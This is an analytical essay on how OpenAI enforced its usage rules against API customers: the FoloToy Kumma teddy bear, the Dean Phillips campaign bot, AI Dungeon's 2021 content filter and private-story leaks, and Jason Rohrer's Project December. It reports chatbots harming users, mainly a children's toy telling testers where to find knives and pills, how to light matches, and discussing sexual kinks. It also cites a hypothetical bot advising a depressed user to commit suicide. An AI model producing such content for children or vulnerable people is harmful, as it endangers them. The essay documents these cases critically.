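Ayfer fixed the check as soon as he heard, and the long posts stopped. The account then posted a few one-sentence replies, apparently written by hand. The reports don't mention a new cap, a new charge or any action by OpenAI. Charging per query, which Ayfer had been considering for other reasons, would probably have deterred the bot better than the captcha, because its owner would have needed a paid account.

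OpenAI had a formal chance to object in its production review, which Vanian reported was already mandatory by late September. Philosopher AI had been live for weeks by then, so either it had passed the review or OpenAI was tolerating it. Strickland still described the app as in operation early the next year.

### A bear with a choice of models

By 2025 OpenAI had long since stopped reviewing products before launch. FoloToy, a toymaker based in Singapore, was selling a stuffed bear called Kumma for $99 on its website. A speaker zipped inside the bear sent whatever the child said to a commercial language model and spoke the reply. The default model was OpenAI's GPT-4o, but the owner could choose another on a web page.

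On 13 November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published its annual toy safety report, *Trouble in Toyland 2025*. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) had bought four talking toys for it and got three of them working. On its default setting, the teddy bear Kumma told them where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, and sometimes also advised them to ask an adult. When they switched it to a model from the French company Mistral, it explained step by step how to light a match.

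Another toy, a small robot called Miko 3, gave away similar information. With the user's age set to five, it told the testers where to look for matches and plastic bags. Kumma stood out for its sexual conversation. According to eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare*, when the testers mentioned "kink", the bear explained the subject and asked about their preferences. In conversations lasting up to an hour, it went into more detail and brought up new sexual topics unprompted.

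The testers were adults trying to provoke the toy. They conceded in CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025) that a child would be unlikely to use that word or follow it up as they had. Their transcripts don't show how often Kumma would give such responses to a real four-year-old. But this is a weak defense of a toy, since even one such conversation with a child is unacceptable.

Before publishing its report, PIRG asked OpenAI why it let toy companies build products for young children on models that it did not allow anyone under 13 to use. OpenAI pointed to its usage policies, which require developers to keep minors safe, and said it monitored its services for violations. On 14 November, the day after the report came out, PIRG announced that OpenAI had suspended FoloToy. In *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (Veltman, 2025), an OpenAI spokesperson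 confirmed the suspension and cited the rule against exploiting, endangering or sexualizing anyone under 18.

The suspension could not have addressed every problem in the report, because the instructions for lighting a match came from Mistral's model. FoloToy's own withdrawal went further. OODA Loop's *AI-Powered Stuffed Animal Pulled From Market After Disturbing Interactions With Children* quotes the company's marketing director announcing a pause in sales of the affected product and an audit of the model, the filters, data protection and the safeguards for children. The company told PIRG that it had stopped selling all its products.

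Within a fortnight, on Monday 24 November, FoloToy announced that it was gradually resuming sales of the bear after "a full week of rigorous review, testing, and reinforcement of our safety modules". PIRG's R.J. Cross told Landymore, in *AI Teddy Bear Back on the Market*, that a week seemed short but that what mattered was whether the toys now behaved better.

It is uncertain which model the bear then used. In *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, Landymore found two versions of OpenAI's new GPT-5.1 on the web page where owners choose a model, and inferred that OpenAI had lifted the suspension. Neither company replied to his questions. A few days later the news agency AFP, citing FoloToy's website, reported that Kumma now ran on Coze, a chatbot platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance (Malay Mail, 28 November 2025). Both reports could be accurate,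 because owners had always been able to choose a model. Coze may have supplied the default and GPT-5.1 an alternative. The following March OpenAI still would not clarify FoloToy's access, and Futurism raised the possibility that FoloToy was using one of OpenAI's open-weight models, which it could run without API access.

The bear later improved. When PIRG tested it again in December, it no longer explained kinks or how to light matches (Harding, 2025, *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*). In PIRG's tests for 2026, Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations even when they ran long (Daily Voice, 2026, *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests*). The improvement could be due to the suspension, the audit, a better model or fear of another bad report, and the tests cannot distinguish between these explanations.

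### Does publicity drive enforcement?

Briefly's *Amazon Still Selling Multiple OpenAI-Powered Teddy Bears*, a summary of a Futurism article, accuses OpenAI of reacting to unflattering headlines instead of looking for misuse itself. It cites several other bears that stayed on Amazon after OpenAI had cut off FoloToy, even though their sellers claimed to use an OpenAI model. The dates of the Kumma case fit the accusation well. OpenAI had been telling PIRG about its monitoring, but there is no sign that it acted against FoloToy until the report was out, when it did so within a day.

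An earlier suspension was also public. In January 2024 a political fundraising group hired Delphi, an AI startup, to build Dean.Bot, which imitated presidential candidate Dean Phillips and talked with voters in real time. The bot carried a disclaimer that it was an AI tool and not the real Phillips. OpenAI suspended Delphi's account late on a Friday, four days before the New Hampshire primary, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI suspends bot developer for Democrat presidential candidate Dean Phillips*. NY1's *OpenAI suspends company over Dean Phillips voice bot* (2024) calls this the first known case of OpenAI restricting the use of AI in a political campaign.

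OpenAI said Delphi had knowingly broken its rules against political campaigning and impersonation. Delphi's co-founder said the company had "incorrectly" believed that the terms allowed the bot, as GigaLaw's *OpenAI Bans Developer Over Bot Mimicking Presidential Candidate* reports. The group planned to try again with an open-source model, according to The Verge's *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action*. A campaign bot broke the rule on campaigning even if it never produced anything shocking.

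The accusation is hard to judge from press reports, because quiet suspensions leave little record. Publicity will therefore look decisive whether it is or not. Suppose OpenAI suspends 200 developers in a year, 196 because its own software flagged them and four after news stories. The public would probably hear only of those four, and the public record would look the same if OpenAI had suspended no one else.

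A proper test of the claim would compare products that broke the same rule equally badly, some of them in the news and some not, and count how many of each OpenAI suspended. The bears on Amazon come closest, but they are a poor comparison because nobody had shown that they misbehaved as Kumma did, and the sellers' claims about the model may have been false. Alilo, a Chinese company, advertised a talking bunny as running on GPT-4o mini, and PIRG got sexual conversation out of it in December 2025. OpenAI told Harding that it had no direct relationship with Alilo, had seen no API traffic from the company's domain, and was investigating. Alilo may have been buying access through a reseller or using another model. A year later the bunny failed PIRG's tests again, so bad publicity had not been enough to get it fixed.

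Publicity did not lead to any recorded suspension of Thoughts or Philosopher AI either. OpenAI also sometimes acts without publicity, as when it threatened to suspend researchers for generating political speeches, though they had not been in the news for doing so. So the claim that OpenAI enforces its rules only in response to publicity is false. It is plausible that publicity makes enforcement quicker and more likely, and Kumma fits this, but four or five cases picked by journalists can't establish it.

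The evidence is better that OpenAI's sign-up checks were not designed to find a product like Kumma. In March 2026 PIRG identified more than 20 toys that claimed to run on OpenAI's models. According to da Costa's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*, PIRG's researchers needed only an email address and a credit card to get access from the major AI companies, and they built teddy bear chatbots in 15 minutes. If a provider does not ask what a product is for, it has to work that out from the traffic. A conversation about kink between two adults breaks no rule, and the words alone may not reveal that the product is meant for a child.

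OpenAI has a respectable defense for acting on outside reports. It has maintained since the GPT-3 beta that it can't find every harm in advance. Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at the company, told Strickland that to make progress on problems such as harmful bias "we have to actually deploy", at first to a small group. She also thought no general filter for bias could be perfect, because what counts as bias depends on the context. On that view, outside reports are a legitimate way to detect harm. OpenAI says it also runs classifiers, a kind of content filter, to help protect minors. But PIRG's testers knew they were talking to a teddy bear, which a classifier might not detect. It would have been strange, and much worse, for OpenAI to do nothing about their transcripts because a newspaper had also seen them.

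The answer justifies acting on outside reports, but not relying on them. Outsiders test products they can buy and that will interest their readers, so a dull product with the same fault may go unnoticed for years. Relying on these reports also makes enforcement partly a matter of chance for developers. If two toymakers have equally bad filters, the one whose toy PIRG happens to order may lose access to its model the next day, just before the holiday season.

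Publicity has since prompted a retailer to act, too. On 23 November 2026, more than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling chatbot toys to children under 16 until independent tests showed the toys were safe. Amazon replied that its sellers had to obey the law. Ten days later, Ulanoff (2026) reported in *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* that Amazon was removing many of the toys and introducing strict safety checks for the rest.

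## AI Dungeon: a new content rule at short notice

OpenAI sometimes acted before any newspaper reported a problem. It later said that in April 2021 a new monitoring system showed that some players of the text adventure AI Dungeon were using the game to produce sexual stories about children. OpenAI told the game's maker, a small Utah company called Latitude, to act immediately. Latitude agreed that the game should not produce such text and hurriedly built a filter. Within days, many players were protesting.

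### A game with no fixed commands

Nick Walton wrote the first version of AI Dungeon in 2019 as a student at Brigham Young University. He had started playing Dungeons & Dragons, in which a human referee improvises an answer to whatever the players try, and he wanted a program that could do the same. His first attempt used a small version of GPT-2 and made players pick from a list of actions. After OpenAI released the full model that November, Walton replaced the list with a text box and put the new version online in December. According to *2019*, a history of the game from 50 Years of Text Games, data transfers cost $50,000 in three days because each new session copied five gigabytes of model data. Within six weeks the game had over a million players and more than six million stories, according to Utah Business. Walton and his brother Alan founded Latitude to turn it into a business.

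In older text adventures, the developer decides which commands the program accepts and prepares a result for each. Walton did neither for AI Dungeon. The model continued whatever the player typed, and no map, inventory or rules limited what could happen next. The text didn't even have to be an adventure, so if a player began an interview with Mahatma Gandhi, the model would write Gandhi's answers.

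AI Dungeon was a clear example of an open-ended application because players could enter any prompt and the story had no end. The constraints that OpenAI recommended to other developers would have spoiled the game.

OpenAI nevertheless made the game a showcase. In the summer of 2020 it gave Latitude early access to GPT-3, and the two companies spent several weeks testing the model and fine-tuning it on text from the game. Latitude announced the result that July as "Dragon", a model for paying subscribers. Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) reported that OpenAI praised the game in its marketing, and that it required most customers, but not Latitude, to use its filters against profanity, hate speech and sexual content. Latitude's own limits on access to GPT-3 were meant to prevent free use of the model and did not restrict sexual content.

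Sexual content had been a problem from the start. Within days of the December launch, Walton acknowledged that several players had sent him examples that left them "feeling deeply uncomfortable". During the first months, players reported that the model sometimes brought children into sexual scenes. Latitude added an optional safe mode that removed replies containing certain words, but some players found that it improved the erotic writing because the model used more euphemisms. For a time, the company tried a filter that replaced "rape" with "respect".

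In February 2021 Walton told Utah Business that Latitude was still working out how to constrain the model. He preferred to help players avoid content they didn't want, and he did not intend to police their stories. The company had just raised $3.3 million from investors.

### OpenAI's demand and Latitude's choice

The two companies give different accounts of who raised the matter. OpenAI told Wired that its monitoring system had discovered the stories. Latitude wrote in *OpenAI and Filters*, a later apology to players, that it had learned in early 2021 that people were publishing such stories and had started the conversation with OpenAI. Both accounts may be true, because Latitude could have noticed the published stories before OpenAI's system detected the private ones.

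It is also unclear whether OpenAI changed its rules or enforced an existing one. Latitude says OpenAI changed its content policy to prohibit the material, but Utah Business reported that the material already violated OpenAI's terms of service. Latitude had previously banned players it caught generating sexual content about children, but now it had to look for such content systematically, including in private stories.

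OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that moderation decisions were sometimes difficult, "but not this one". Latitude agreed with the prohibition but says it faced an unpleasant choice between writing its own filter in a very short time and adopting OpenAI's, which also blocked sex between adults and the kind of violence common in fantasy games. It chose to write its own, and recalled that "the risk of getting shut down was real".

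Only Latitude has described the choice in these terms, and it did so while trying to win back angry customers, which gave it a motive to stress the pressure from OpenAI. It doesn't state the deadline in days. But OpenAI did demand immediate action, and it could certainly have cut Latitude off. Latitude built its own filter, but by early May an OpenAI spokesperson told Wired that the company now had to use OpenAI's filtering technology.

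Latitude switched on its filter on Monday 26 April without telling the players or the volunteers who moderated the game's online forums. Some players began to get the message "The AI doesn't know what to say", and they worked out by experiment which subjects caused it. The next day Latitude explained in a blog post that it was testing a system to prevent sexual content involving minors, and promised to keep supporting sexual content between consenting adults, violence and profanity. It admitted that it should have warned people.

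### How an "8-year-old laptop" set off the filter

Latitude later described its filter as a simple solution, poorly executed. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* calls it a blocklist, meant to stop both players and the model from producing the forbidden text. Banning individual words would not have worked, because "boy" is an ordinary word and Latitude allowed sexual vocabulary in stories about adults. The filter had to catch words for children in combination with sexual words.

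Latitude did not publish the exact rule, but the mistakes suggest that the filter searched for signs of a child near anything sexual or coarse, without checking how the words were related. In the best-known example, which TechSpot gives in full as "I turn on my 8-year-old laptop", "turn on" can have a sexual meaning and "8-year-old" usually describes a child. A filter that searched for both would block the sentence, even though the age refers to the laptop.

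Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* gave other examples. One player's story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle triggered the filter just after the player used the word "fuck". In another story, the same person played a mother leaving for work, and the filter blocked her from hugging her children goodbye. Walton told Vice that these flags were errors and that Latitude was working on ways for users to report them.

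Players posted screenshots of passages the filter should have stopped but didn't, so loosening it would have risked letting more through. Nobody published a rate for either kind of error, and the screenshots can't establish one, because people who collect a filter's mistakes have no reason to collect its successes. Latitude provided better evidence that false positives were numerous when it conceded that they made it difficult for even players who understood the rule to write stories. The company had little to gain by exaggerating the problem.

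False positives could interrupt a story or get a player banned. The first version of the filter banned some players automatically, and Latitude admits that it banned some of them wrongly.

The model had generated some of the offending text itself. Members of the community discovered unsafe material in the stories Latitude had used to fine-tune it. Latitude removed the material and trained a new model, but then found that OpenAI's underlying model had unsafe data in it too. The game therefore kept producing forbidden text in players' stories, and Latitude banned some players for words the model had generated. Latitude has apologised for this and says it should have screened its data better.

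### Who could read a private story

Latitude's blog post also told players that its staff would review flagged passages to improve the filter, enforce the rules and comply with the law. The company later said on the chat service Discord that a moderator would stop reading if the filter had made a mistake, but otherwise might look through the player's other stories. Walton told Vice that this happened in "very few cases".

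Many players found the new policy intolerable. They had treated unpublished stories as private, and some had written things they would not have shown anyone. One told Vice that he used the game to explore sexual fantasies that his wife didn't share. Another had used it to work through their experience of childhood sexual abuse, and compared the policy to finding a hidden camera in the bedroom. They accepted that Latitude had to moderate, but objected to a crude filter determining when a stranger could read their writing.

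On Wednesday 28 April, players learned that a flaw separate from the filter had also exposed private stories. A security researcher known as AetherDevSecOps described it in a report, reposted as *Leak in AI Dungeon made all stories publicly accessible* (2021). When a player voted for a story, the game's server could be made to send back the whole story, even if its author had never published it. Latitude numbered the stories in sequence, so a program could count upwards and read about a thousand a minute. The researcher had found and reported the same flaw once before.

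This time the researcher told Latitude about the flaw on 19 April and waited for the company to fix it before publishing. Latitude states in *2021 API Vulnerability* that, to its knowledge, nobody else used the flaw to take data, and that it took too long to inform its players.

The researcher had downloaded all of the roughly 343,000 adventures created over four days in April. The researcher then removed copies, any adventures beyond a user's fifth, opening prompts, multiplayer entries and everything the model had written. This left 188,000 adventures containing 3.9 million entries that players had typed. A program searched those entries for listed words and counted an adventure as explicit if it found a word with only a sexual use. It counted an adventure as NSFW ("not safe for work") if it found either such a word or one with both sexual and non-sexual uses. The program classed 46.3% of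 the adventures as NSFW, including the 31.4% it classed as explicit.

The researcher called both figures lower bounds because the word list was incomplete. That is doubtful for the larger figure, which could also include innocent stories that contained an ambiguous word. Latitude's filter, which also searched for words, had the same weakness. The 31.4% figure is more reliable because the words used to calculate it had no other common use.

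The report counted stories but then referred to "almost half of the userbase", which it had not measured. Neither figure shows how many stories involved children, and OpenAI and Latitude have not published that number. But the analysis does show that sexual fiction was an ordinary use of the game, which made the prospect of strangers reading flagged stories more alarming.

A month later, on 27 May, Latitude learned that someone had posted around 100 excerpts of private text from AI Dungeon stories on the message board 4chan. Latitude's *Taskup Data Incident* traces them to a contractor working for Taskup, a company used by the firm that labelled data for OpenAI. The contractor's job was to label text to help OpenAI better detect sexual content involving children. Latitude says that OpenAI had shared players' stories without Latitude's knowledge or permission, and that OpenAI stopped sending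 samples to the labelling firm after the leak.

The contractor also claimed to have information that would identify one player, but never released it. Latitude delayed telling its players about the leak, partly on its lawyers' advice and partly, it says, because OpenAI had to approve all its public statements. The players had worried about Latitude's own moderators, but this leak came through a subcontractor of OpenAI, and most players could not have known that someone in that position had access.

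Players argued about the filter so much on the unofficial Discord server that the moderators temporarily shut it down to get some sleep. According to Utah Business, the game's rating on Google Play, once as high as 4.8, had dropped to 2.6 about three weeks after the filter arrived and was still falling. Players were deliberately trying to lower the rating, so it is a better measure of their anger than of lost business. Many said they had cancelled their subscriptions, but Latitude released no figures.

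### The settlement of August 2021

In mid-August Latitude announced that it had agreed on a new approach with OpenAI. Techdirt quotes the announcement. From then on, the game handled a player's turn as follows:

1. The player types an action or a line of dialogue, and the game prepares a request with the recent part of the story.
2. OpenAI's filter checks the request.
3. If the request passes, OpenAI's model writes the next passage.
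4. If the request trips the filter, the game sends it to one of Latitude's own models.
5. Latitude's model continues the story, subject to Latitude's content policy, and the player carries on with a slower reply.

In April, players couldn't continue if the filter flagged their text, and some lost their accounts. Now a flag from OpenAI's filter only changed which model wrote the next paragraph. If the filter wrongly flagged a sword fight or an adult love scene, the player had to wait longer and perhaps got weaker prose. OpenAI kept its model from writing text it didn't want to supply, while Latitude could still allow adult stories. Sexual content about children remained forbidden on Latitude's models too. Latitude also stopped having people read private stories that month.

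Latitude had already been switching the game between GPT-2 and GPT-3 since the previous summer, when GPT-2 began writing the first reply to players' own openings. A version of the August arrangement may therefore have been technically possible in April, though Latitude would still have needed OpenAI's consent and a model good enough to take over a story halfway through.

### Was the haste justified?

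OpenAI had a good reason to insist on speed. It had found its model writing sexual text about children, and taking longer to perfect a filter would have let that continue. It didn't need to show that a particular child would be harmed before refusing to supply such text. A few players asked how the filter would protect any real person, but their objection was to the ban itself, which Latitude and many of its users accepted.

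The companies were partly responsible for the emergency. Players had been reporting the problem since the game's first months, well over a year before the demand. OpenAI later spent weeks fine-tuning GPT-3 with Latitude, exempted the game from its filters and advertised it. Either company could have started on a careful filter in the summer of 2020, when there was no deadline.

Speed also doesn't explain everything that went wrong in April. Latitude could have told players about the test on the day it began. It could have blocked the forbidden text immediately but banned players only after a person had checked, which would have protected innocent players without weakening the content rule. It is harder to determine who was responsible for staff reading players' stories. Latitude maintains that it had to moderate stories manually to remain compliant with OpenAI, but no document from OpenAI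 confirms this. In April, Walton told Vice only that staff were checking the system's accuracy and removing content that broke the terms. If OpenAI was already approving Latitude's statements, that might explain why he didn't mention the requirement.

The players were partly right that the restrictions would broaden. On the day the filter appeared, one of them wrote on Discord that almost everyone might accept a ban on underage content, but that the company would expand its censorship "increasingly and arbitrarily" over time. Latitude kept its promise to support adult fiction. But OpenAI brought the game under its general filter within about two weeks, and that November it banned adult content for all its API customers. Even if Latitude's promise was sincere, players who wrote only about adults had reason to feel insecure.

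### New suppliers and a new rival

NovelAI launched on 28 April 2021, two days after the filter went live, as a writing service for people who wanted something like AI Dungeon without OpenAI's oversight. Its founders promised to treat users better than Latitude had. A reporter for Utah Business watched its Discord server grow from zero to over 6,000 members in a few days, before there was a product to test.

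NovelAI launched on 15 June. It ran on a version of GPT-Neo, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI, which NovelAI's developers had fine-tuned for fiction. A day later they gave their highest-paying subscribers a larger model based on EleutherAI's GPT-J. The two models had 2.7 billion and 6 billion parameters, compared with 175 billion for GPT-3, so subscribers gave up a good deal of capability. Even so, NovelAI had about 40,000 users within three months.

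Because NovelAI ran on open-weight models, no provider could send it the kind of demand that OpenAI had sent Latitude. NovelAI alone decided what limits to set, which both writers of innocent stories and the people whose stories had prompted OpenAI's demand could welcome. The demand changed what OpenAI's own model would write, but it did not restrict what players could generate elsewhere after they left.

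Latitude also moved away from OpenAI. It hasn't given the date, but by 2023 it had a different primary provider, demanded stricter data protection from its suppliers, and had rebuilt the game so that it didn't depend on any one of them. It had also stopped punishing players for private stories. Latitude's *How does content moderation work?* promises no flags, suspensions or bans for anything in unpublished single-player games, and no human review. The game generates several replies to each entry, so that if one fails the filter it can show the player another. If none passes, the player gets a message with suggestions for continuing. Latitude also encrypts stored stories, although it has to decrypt the relevant parts to send them to a model.

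Latitude still bans content that sexually exploits children and still has a filter for it. Its *What are the AI Safety Settings?* tells players that the filter is "not always 100% accurate" and that they needn't worry if it makes a mistake. Under the new rules, such a mistake has few consequences for players.

Latitude is still in business. In April 2026 GamesBeat reported that AI Dungeon's community numbered in the millions. That month Latitude launched Voyage, a role-playing platform on which a separate program tracks health, possessions and relationships while the language model narrates, and in August it opened Voyage to everyone. Investment received two months before the crisis probably helped the company survive, as did having its own models to fall back on. Its losses of subscribers and revenue from the crisis are unknown.

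Latitude still depends on the large providers for Voyage. The product runs on Google's Gemini models, according to Outlook Respawn's *Design Your Own World* (2026), and Google's AI Futures Fund is one of Latitude's investors.

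## Project December: a chatbot closed after a newspaper story

Three months after Latitude's filter went live, *The Jessica Simulation* (Fagone, 2021), published in the San Francisco Chronicle, drew attention to Project December, a much smaller product that gave people just as much freedom with GPT-3. Jason Rohrer wrote Project December on a laptop in August 2020, while he and his family moved between rented houses to escape wildfire smoke in California.

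The site offered bots that ran on GPT-2, which anyone could install, and on GPT-3, which was in a closed test. Rohrer had no permission to use GPT-3, but one of his Twitter followers had sent him a login, and he used it to open the model to the public. Project December therefore broke OpenAI's rules from the start. By the summer of 2021 Rohrer was dealing with OpenAI directly, but it is unclear when the company first gave him his own access or whether it ever reviewed the site.

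An account cost $5 and came with 1,000 credits. Users assigned some of these credits to a bot before a conversation and could not add more once the conversation began. At the rates Rohrer gave CodeNewbie, 100 credits bought roughly 100 short replies from a GPT-2 bot but only about 16 from a GPT-3 bot. The initial $5 therefore bought about 160 GPT-3 replies, at about three cents each. As the credits ran low, static spread across the screen and the bot became incoherent, and then a red message appeared saying that the bot was dead.

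Rohrer used credits mainly to pass on his costs. He knew that AI Dungeon's free demos had often left its creator with a computing bill of $20,000 a month, and he thought a running charge during the chat would spoil it. The credits also limited how much text a user could get for a given sum, which OpenAI would have liked. The site followed few of OpenAI's other recommended constraints.

Users could talk to ready-made bots, including a friendly one called Samantha, one that imitated Shakespeare, and C41N, which described humans as cockroaches. They could also build their own from a name, a short introductory paragraph and one sample of how the character spoke. One user made about 125 bots. Rohrer found that beginners tended to write too much and got bots that lectured them.

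When a friend asked Rohrer whether he could create a character that was suffering, he did so at once. The character begged for release and called him a monster, though its description differed from Samantha's by only a few words. This flexibility was the site's main attraction, but it would have made a production review nearly useless, because a reviewer who had approved Samantha would have learned very little about the next bot a customer might write.

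### Joshua Barbeau and the Jessica bot

Joshua Barbeau, a 33-year-old freelance writer in Ontario, had lost his fiancée, Jessica Pereira, to liver disease in 2012. In the early hours of 24 September 2020 he spent an hour writing a paragraph about her, added a few of her old messages and gave the bot 1,000 credits. Near the start, he told it that it was a computer simulation. He chatted with it on and off for ten hours, stopping to sleep, and at one point he wept. He had written letters to her in grief therapy, but had found the illusion hard to sustain because nobody answered them.

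The bot mistakenly called Pereira's sister "our daughter" and invented nicknames she had never had. Barbeau corrected it and carried on, as he had when Pereira was confused in hospital. The first conversation used almost half the bot's life, so he rationed the rest. He stopped in March 2021, with about a third left, because he did not want to watch it die. He felt the chats had eased his guilt about outliving her.

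Fagone verified that the conversations were real. Barbeau had saved them as images, which he could have altered, so with his permission Rohrer gave Fagone the bot's creation date and the last 200 words the site had stored. These matched the images exactly. The therapeutic benefit is less certain, because it rests on one man's account of his own mood. Another user who tried to simulate a dead relative was less impressed with the replies. In his notes to a republished version, *The Simulation of Jessica*, Fagone (2021) acknowledged that Barbeau might unconsciously have prompted the bot to say what he wanted to hear.

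Pereira's mother was glad if the chats had comforted him, but avoided reading them. Pereira's sister Amanda read them and doubted that this was a healthy way to mourn. She asked what would happen if the AI became unavailable, and whether the user would then have to grieve again.

### From the story to the cut-off

The Chronicle published the story on 23 July 2021. Rohrer asked OpenAI for more capacity, and within days of publication the company told him that it was concerned about people training bots to be racist or overtly sexual, according to Futurism. Rohrer believed that OpenAI had acted as soon as it noticed his site. But Fagone had asked OpenAI for an interview before publication, and a spokesperson had declined to make anyone available, so someone at the company may already have known about Project December. Even if OpenAI first learned of the site from Rohrer's request for capacity,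 the story is the most likely reason he needed more.

A newspaper article also led OpenAI to suspend Delphi, the startup behind the Dean Phillips bot, in 2024. NY1 cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI acted in response to an earlier Post article, which had pointed out that OpenAI's rules banned such uses. One founder of the group that had hired Delphi was a former chief of staff to Sam Altman, but this connection made no visible difference.

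OpenAI told Rohrer to water down the project or close it. We know most about the monitoring condition. Rohrer said on the podcast that OpenAI wanted him to record all his users' conversations and flag some of them. He refused, calling this a gross violation of their privacy.

The other conditions are less clear. OpenAI's concern about racist and sexual bots suggests that "dilute" meant limiting what users could build, filtering what the bots wrote, or both. But neither Futurism nor Gadgets 360 describes a specific limit or filter, and Rohrer's recorded reasons for refusing concern only the monitoring.

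On 1 September Rohrer posted OpenAI's email ending his access, which he called "Samantha's death sentence". Press accounts of the email give no hour for the cut-off and mention no extension. The cut-off had taken effect by 11 September, when Rohrer warned other developers on Twitter to stop using GPT-3. He also said that even he could no longer talk to Samantha. So he had at most ten days after the final notice, and possibly only one, whatever his contract entitled him to. The dispute had lasted about five weeks by then, so the decision can't have been a complete surprise.

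In his 11 September tweet, Rohrer accused OpenAI of searching all prompts for the name "Samantha" and closing any account that matched. Gadgets 360 repeated the accusation without confirming it. OpenAI could have had an ordinary reason for such a search, since a developer who had started with someone else's login might well try another.

Almost everything known about the dispute comes from Rohrer. His admissions that he used a borrowed login, escaped OpenAI's notice and refused the monitoring are believable because they don't help his case. The email and its date are also hard to doubt. But his account cannot establish whether OpenAI offered a compromise, whether it had found harmful conversations, or whether the login counted against him. This one case also doesn't show how OpenAI treated other companion bots.

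Without GPT-3, Samantha had to use weaker models such as GPT-2 and GPT-J, which the site already had. Futurism reported that Rohrer eventually chose to shut the bot down. Project December could have continued without it, since its other bots could run on the same models. The 2021 coverage doesn't show whether the site was still running in 2026.

### Privacy, consent and bad advice

OpenAI objected in print to open-ended companions because users might become attached to them, misuse them or rely on them for high-stakes advice. It gave Rohrer two examples of the last risk. In one, a depressed person asks a bot whether to commit suicide, and the bot says yes. In the other, a voter asks a bot whom to vote for and follows its suggestion.

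Rohrer found the second example silly and the general idea of a dangerous chatbot laughable. He said his users were "consenting adults" who could decide for themselves what to type into their own computers. This argument is strong for sexual or gloomy conversations that someone else finds distasteful, but much weaker for suicidal users, who may be in no state to weigh the risk. Providing an email address and $5 also doesn't prove that a customer is an adult.

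Rohrer's argument from privacy was better, though he overstated it. He told The Register that talking to a bot was "the most private conversation you can have", because no other person was involved. But every message to a GPT-3 bot passed through OpenAI's computers, and if the company was searching prompts for Samantha's name, it could evidently read them. Rohrer's own site also kept a little of each chat. *The Jessica Simulation* reports that he ordinarily could not see users' logs, but Fagone wrote in the later notes that Rohrer normally did not look at this information. If the second version is right, his users' privacy depended partly on his choosing not to look.

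Even so, a complete archive of conversations would have been a far greater risk than a 200-word buffer. That May, a contractor labelling data for OpenAI had leaked private AI Dungeon stories, and people talking to a simulation of a dead relative had at least as much to lose from a leak. A program could instead have checked each message for signs of suicidal intent, shown the user a helpline number and stored nothing. Neither side is known to have proposed this.

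Third, Rohrer argued on artistic grounds that a model should be able to play any part, including a repellent one. He asked who would play Hitler in an AI version of the comedy *Jojo Rabbit* if developers removed everything racist from its training text. He also complained that the makers of GPT-J had left out the records of the US Congress because some of the old debates were racist. The same objection applies to a filter that blocks by subject, since it can't distinguish a villain's speech from an endorsement of it, but it doesn't apply to a demand for monitoring.

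At least one journalist took OpenAI's side. The Next Web's *I can’t believe I have to say this* (2021) dismissed Samantha as "yet another silly little snake oil project" and compared talking to it to using a Ouija board. The journalist did not object to people finding comfort in a chatbot, but thought experts did harm by encouraging the public to believe that AI was nearly sentient. People who believed that, the journalist argued, might also trust a car to drive itself or buy software that claimed to predict crime.

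Rohrer had given the critic some grounds for complaint. He had called GPT-3 perhaps the first machine with a soul, and told The Register that humanity was as close to a sentient machine as it had ever been. On the podcast he was more careful and said that it was "probably just a trick". Barbeau always knew that he was talking to software. The critic's complaint is about how Rohrer and the press described the bot, and an honest label would largely address it. It has little to do with attachment or bad advice, so it is a separate objection to Project December and does not strengthen OpenAI's.

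Readers of the Chronicle's story also objected that the dead cannot consent. Some asked their relatives not to bring them back as chatbots, Fagone told Apple News. Rohrer's wife had thought of simulating the dead before Barbeau did it, but she kept the idea from her husband because she feared that a business built on it would exploit grief. Rohrer replied that, unlike a medium, he would tell customers plainly that they were talking to a simulation.

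OpenAI's later rules come close to his position. By 2023 it required a product that simulated a real person to have that person's explicit consent or carry a clear label such as "simulated" or "parody". The University of Bergen's *Bringing back and passing on* (2023) concludes that this prohibited bots of the dead, who cannot consent. But the rule, as the article quotes it, accepts a label instead of consent, so a clearly labelled Jessica bot would have satisfied that clause, although OpenAI could still have objected on other grounds.

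### Companions after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT fifteen months after cutting off Samantha. By February 2026, ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users, and open-ended chat had become the company's main product.

This is awkward for OpenAI, but it doesn't prove Rohrer right. OpenAI can filter and monitor ChatGPT as it sees fit, while Rohrer had refused to monitor his site at all. But ChatGPT's popularity made it possible to test OpenAI's old worries on a scale that Project December, with its $5 accounts, could never have reached.

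Later events have supported the worry about attachment. In early 2023 the companion app Replika removed much of its bots' capacity for intimate conversation. Prothom Alo's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* describes a user in Denver who called his feelings about the change grief. Through online forums, he met a woman in California who was mourning her own bot. Replika sold companionship, so its users' strong feelings are perhaps to be expected.

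People became attached to GPT-4o even though it was a general-purpose model. Its users had already persuaded OpenAI to keep it once. When the company announced that it would withdraw the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, they protested again, partly because they found its successor cold, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune. According to OpenAI, only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose GPT-4o every day, which is about 900,000 people if the percentage refers to weekly users. Some of them no doubt just preferred its prose, so the figure doesn't show how many were emotionally dependent on the model.

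OpenAI's own research also found a small group of people who used its chatbot very heavily. Platformer's *These founders realized their bot was unsafe — and actually shut it down* compares this with the experience of Luke Whiting and a friend, who built a chatbot and found that a small subset of users talked to it incessantly. Heavy use doesn't establish harm, and loneliness may be more a cause of chatbot use than a result of it. Either way, the heaviest users are likely to include the most vulnerable, so the direction of causation matters less to a provider deciding how much care to take.

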